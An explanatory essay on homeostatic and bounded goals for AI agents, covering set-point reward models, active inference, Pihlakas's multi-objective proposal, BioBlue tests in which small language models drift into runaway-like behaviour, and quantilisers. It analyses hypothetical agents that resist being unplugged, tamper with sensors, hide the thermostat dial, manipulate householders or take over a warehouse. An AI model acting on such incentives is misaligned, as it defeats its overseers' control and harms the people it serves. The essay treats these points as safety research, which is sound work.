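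The sum of deviations on the right is a cost function. The agent is therefore a utility maximiser whose utility peaks at a set point, and unlike a thermostat, it can act before there is an error to correct. In one set of experiments, animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank daily and had disappeared after eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm itself at the signal, because this made the later deviations smaller.

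The agent has to estimate how much good an outcome will do, and the estimate can be wrong. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain judges food and drink by taste, which would explain the appeal of saccharin. To model very tasty food, they add a constant *T* to its reward. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, *T* is 6, and the agent judges each one-unit bite separately. It takes a third bite beyond the set point because the drive rises by 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than *T*. It refuses the fourth, which would raise the drive by 7, so it stops 3 units above an unchanged set point.

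Keramati and Gutkin also argue that such an agent can learn to avoid lethal states without visiting them. Their simulated agents moved one unit at a time, so they tended to step back before they got far from the set point, and each step back made going out again less attractive. But of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, at least one strayed to 61 and would have died if 50 had been lethal. The argument also doesn't apply where a single action can do irreversible harm.

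Later work has remained mostly about animals. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to eating over long periods.

### Expecting to find water

In active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, the designer gives the agent a probability distribution over its own future observations instead of a reward. The distribution assigns high probabilities to the observations the agent should bring about, and the agent acts to make its observations fit. The *surprise* of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability in that distribution, so an improbable observation, such as a fish finding itself on land, has high surprise.

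Keramati and Gutkin show how close this is to their own theory. If the probability of a bodily state is proportional to *e*^(−*D*), where *D* is the state's drive, then its surprise equals *D* plus a constant, so the least surprising state is the set point. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their model to the brain circuits that choose actions, and also interprets choice and learning as ways of reducing surprise.

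The logarithm of the probability behaves like a utility. Suppose an agent expects to find water with probability 0.9 and no water with probability 0.1. Finding water scores ln 0.9 = −0.1 and finding none scores ln 0.1 = −2.3, so water is 2.2 better, and the agent averages these scores over what a plan might lead to. But it also adds a term for what it expects to learn:

value of a plan = expected ln *p*(observation) + expected information gain.

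(Researchers call this quantity, with its sign reversed, the *expected free energy*.)

An example with two taps shows what the second term adds. Tap A works half the time, at random. Tap B either always works or never does, and the agent thinks these equally likely. The first turn of either tap has an even chance of giving water. By turning B, the agent also learns whether B works, which is worth ln 2 = 0.69, so it tries B. A utility maximiser that will need many drinks would also try B, because it can keep using B if it works.

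The two designs can choose differently when the information is useless. Suppose tap C works at random one time in five, but turning it also reveals how a hidden coin has landed. Compared with A, the agent loses 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66 in expected water and gains 0.69 in information, so it chooses C. An agent that cared only about water would not. If the designer raises the expectation of water to 0.999, the loss grows to 2.1 and the agent goes back to A. The strength of the expectations therefore determines how much expected water the agent will give up for information. The information term can't be absorbed into a fixed list of utilities for water and no water, because its size depends on how unsure the agent was. If the agent had already been 99% sure of the coin, looking would have been worth only 0.06.

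Curiosity is useful in an agent that has to find its way around, and a designer who leaves it out has to hope that long-term planning will produce it. Curiosity also gives the agent another reason to act when all its needs are met.

### Too much of a good thing

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, wants AI systems to have many goals of the homeostatic kind. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas objects that discussions of AI risk usually assume an agent that pushes one quantity up forever. Animals have several needs, and too much of something is bad for the very need it serves, as anyone who has overeaten knows. Pihlakas proposes to give each goal its own set point *sᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, and to have the agent maximise

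−Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *sᵢ*)².

The table compares this with two other ways of combining food and drink, when the right amount of each is 10 and the weights are 1.

| Food | Drink | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Minus squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 6.3 | −8 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 4.5 | −200 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 5.0 | −325 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 | −8,200 |

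Under the plain sum, a big enough meal makes up for having nothing to drink. Square roots give diminishing returns, which Pihlakas recommends for goals that have no natural upper limit. They favour balance when the total is the same, but with 100 units of food the surplus again outweighs the shortage. The last column is the only one in which extra food never helps.

The formula is a utility function, although Pihlakas contrasts the approach with "utility maximisation". Control engineers will recognise it as their quadratic cost, with a set point for each variable. Pihlakas sees the resemblance, and asks why people don't talk about "cybernetic alignment". The proposal changes the shape of the function that the agent maximises, but the agent may still plan and search as hard as any other maximiser.

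Squaring makes the penalty for a shortage depend on how the designer records it. A single shortage of 100 gives a penalty of 10,000, but the same shortage recorded as 1 for each of a hundred people gives a total of only 100. Pihlakas warns of this and suggests measuring harm at several levels, such as the individual and the community. Timing also matters, because an agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its day going back and forth between them and get little of either.

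### Potatoes for a hundred steps

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether agents respect such goals. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) reduced the idea to numbers so that they could test language models. They ran each task ten times for 100 steps on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the simplest task, each model had to hold one bodily variable near a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat. Random changes pushed the variable up or down. At each step the model received the current level and a reward that fell only if the level was too far above or below the target. Both models largely succeeded.

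The next task had two such variables, A and B, each with its own supply of food and a target of 100. Neither affected the other. An agent could have passed by following a short rule, which was to eat the difference if a variable was below 100 and otherwise eat nothing. Both models repeatedly made mistakes. Here are some steps from one run of GPT-4o mini.

| Step | Eaten for A, for B | A, compared with target | B, compared with target |
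|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 8 | 0, 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 30 | 3, 0 | +4 | +301 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0, 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0, 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6, 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe such failures as resembling runaway optimisers. The outcome does look like that, but every extra unit of B lowered the reward further, so a system maximising reward would have stopped. The model also kept correcting A. At the last step A was 6 short, and the model ate exactly 6. The amounts of B, which were 15, 20, 25 and 30, look more like the continuation of a sequence than the pursuit of a goal.

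Another task suggests the same thing. The model could harvest up to ten units a step, divided between two goods with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run GPT-4o mini began with 5 and 5, then moved one unit from the first good to the second at each step until it reached 0 and 10. It repeated that split until the end, finishing with 125 of one good and 1,105 of the other, although its instructions in that run said that balance was beneficial. In a run without this hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted the other way and reached 10 and 0 by step 11. In the last task, harvesting a crop that regrows, GPT-4o mini began repeating the harvest sequence 2, 3, 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the crop to regrow well.

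Many failures came after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for about forty steps before B began to climb. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, also report that a model usually doesn't recover once it has gone wrong, and that the hint about balance helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure. The models were far below the limit on how much text they could take in.

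Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The models may imitate their own recent actions. Their training may have taught them that more reward is always better, or may have combined goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness by simple addition. Long repetition may also put a model into an unusual internal state. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A simple follow-up would be to hide the record of earlier steps, which the task doesn't require, and show the model only the current levels. If the runaway sequences stopped, imitation would be the most likely cause, and the fix would be to make the model more like a thermostat, with no record of past actions to copy.

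Pihlakas and Kuriakose published the logs and selected examples but no failure rates, so it is harder to say how often the models failed. Pihlakas and colleagues distrusted averages because runs fail at different steps, and if half neglect one variable and half neglect the other, the average looks balanced. That is a good argument against averaging the levels, but one could still count the failed runs. The closest support from another team is Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs and seldom recovered, and the failures had no clear connection with a full memory. These results are better evidence that this kind of failure is worth testing for than of how common it is in current models.

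### A hundred paperclips by Friday

Pihlakas argues that a capable agent that pursued its set points perfectly would be safer than an ordinary maximiser because it would stop once it reached them. If its task were to make 100 paperclips, it would make 100 and then stop.

Suppose an office program must have exactly 100 paperclips in the cupboard on Friday, and a surplus counts as failure. The figures in this table are invented.

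| Plan | How often a person would choose it | Chance of exactly 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Order a box | 60% | 90% |
| Order a box and count the clips | 30% | 97% |
| Order two boxes, count out 100 and check | 9.9% | 99% |
| Take over the warehouse and guard the cupboard | 0.1% | 99.99% |

If a program's goal is to have 100 paperclips in a warehouse, a 101st clip adds nothing. But a program that maximises its chance of success still takes over the warehouse, because it can nearly always make success a little more certain. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* about a machine with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips, which might go on counting them forever. If the machine puts the chance of a miscount at 1%, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was, the first recount raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, and so on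 without end.

Pihlakas anticipates part of this and replies that checking needs a limit too. If each recount carries a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, the program recounts once and stops. The broader reply is that clips shouldn't be the only goal. If another goal is to disturb the warehouse staff as little as possible, with a set point of zero, the takeover scores very badly.

The bounded goal makes this reply more convincing. Taking over the warehouse raises the chance of success by only 0.99 percentage points over the next best plan, so even a mild penalty for the disturbance would prevent it. For a program built to make as many clips as possible, the warehouse might be worth a billion clips, and the penalty would have to outweigh all of them. But somebody still has to think of the penalty. If the takeover harms something left out of the program's goals, the program will go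 ahead to gain the 0.99 percentage points, and Wiener's factory owner will have the same problem as before.

Making paperclips by Friday is also an unusually easy case because the task ends, whereas holding a house at 20 °C is an ongoing task. If the fuel supply has a one in a thousand chance of failing each winter, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred winters is 9.5%. Filling enough spare tanks to cut the risk each winter to one in ten thousand reduces the risk over a hundred winters to 1%. The tanks become more useful the longer the agent looks ahead, and the agent has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to prevent itself from being unplugged.

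Pihlakas grants that homeostatic goals can be unbounded over time, but thinks the agent needn't plan far ahead, because its set points may change and long-range speculation would be wasted. Discounting can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount factor of *γ* = 0.9, a deviation fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of a present one, so the agent gives little weight to distant fuel shortages. With *γ* = 0.999 it counts for 95%. But the shortsightedness that protects people also makes the agent worse at its job, since a heating system that ignores next month's needs will let the house run out of fuel.

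An agent that scores itself by a thermometer can get a perfect score by tampering with the thermometer so that it always reads 20, and would then have a reason to guard it from anyone who wanted to repair it. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) mentions a cleaning robot that switches off its camera to avoid registering any mess, and imagines a powerful predictor that seizes resources to make sure it receives only inputs it can easily predict. The second example is a concern for active inference, where success means receiving the expected observations. A set point doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. An agent that wants ever more of something can always seek a higher reading, while a homeostatic agent has nothing more to gain once the reading stays at its set point. It might then be harmless, or it might put all its effort into protecting the false reading.

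Kiefer argues that digital agents cheat like this because they have no real motivation. On this view, only systems whose physical processes and thinking are inseparable, as in living things, have desires, and copying the brain's cost functions into a computer isn't enough. But animals with real needs also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but doesn't nourish them, so a system can go wrong by relying on a poor sensor whether or not it has real motivation.

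### Searching less hard

The other way to restrain the office program is to keep the goal and limit the search. Simon's satisficer takes the first plan that is good enough. With a threshold of 95%, three of the four plans pass, and the program carries out whichever of them it considers first. That plan will usually be harmless if the program considers ordinary plans first. But the warehouse plan also passes, and a program that generates plans in an odd order may reach it early.

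In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful version called a *quantiliser*. The designer starts with a *base distribution* of actions thought to be fairly safe, such as what people would do in the same job. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from these in proportion to their probability in the base distribution.

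With *q* = 10%, the office program keeps the two-box plan (9.9%) and the warehouse plan (0.1%). It therefore takes over the warehouse one time in a hundred, whereas a maximiser would always do so. In general, restricting the choice to a fraction *q* makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the average harm is at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause. This limit covers even harms that nobody has thought of, which a list of goals cannot guarantee.

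The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If people themselves would do something disastrous 5% of the time, setting *q* = 10% limits the chance of disaster only to 50%. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. An office program that takes over the warehouse one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred orders, compared with 9.5% for the people it imitates. A smaller *q* gives better results but increases the risk, so the method is of little use to a designer who wants a program to do things no person would think of.

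A designer can combine the approaches. If a quantiliser ranks its plans by Pihlakas's formula, a plan that disturbs the warehouse staff drops out of the best tenth, and the limit on the search guards against harms that the formula leaves out.

### Who may turn the dial

Keramati and Gutkin treat set points as fixed by evolution. People have to choose an artificial agent's set points, and Pihlakas expects that they will want to change them. The agent should neither resist such changes nor cause them.

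It is hard to write a score that gives an agent no reason either to prevent changes to its target or to bring them about. Suppose the householder plans to turn the thermostat dial from 20 to 17. If the agent scores next week's temperature against today's setting, it will incur a penalty of 3² = 9 at every step after the change, so it has a reason to hide the dial. If it scores each moment's temperature against the setting at that moment, it has no reason to prevent the change. But in a cold spell, when the furnace can warm the room only to 17, it can avoid the same 9-point penalty by persuading the householder to lower the dial to 17. Pihlakas says that the general principles are in place but the details still need to be worked out and tested, and also suggests that a command to shut down might become a command to slow down, since people may come to depend on some systems too much to switch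 them off.

When many people share an agent, they have to agree on its settings. Aliman and Kester propose that society, or its representatives, write the goals explicitly with the help of science and revise them at regular intervals, as a democracy holds elections. They assume that moral opinion won't change much between revisions. An agent that scores the future by its present goals would have an incentive to influence the next revision, just as it would with the householder's dial. Pihlakas adds that when agents work under a chain of authority, auditors should be able to hold the people at the top liable for what the agents do.

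The formula for combining people's wishes also matters. If three people want 18, 18 and 24 °C, the sum of squared distances from the setting to each person's wish is smallest at 20, the average. With plain distances, the best setting is 18, and the third person is outvoted. Squaring keeps a need from going badly unmet, but it also rewards exaggeration. The person who wants 24 can move the setting to 22 by claiming to want 30, whereas with plain distances it would stay at 18.
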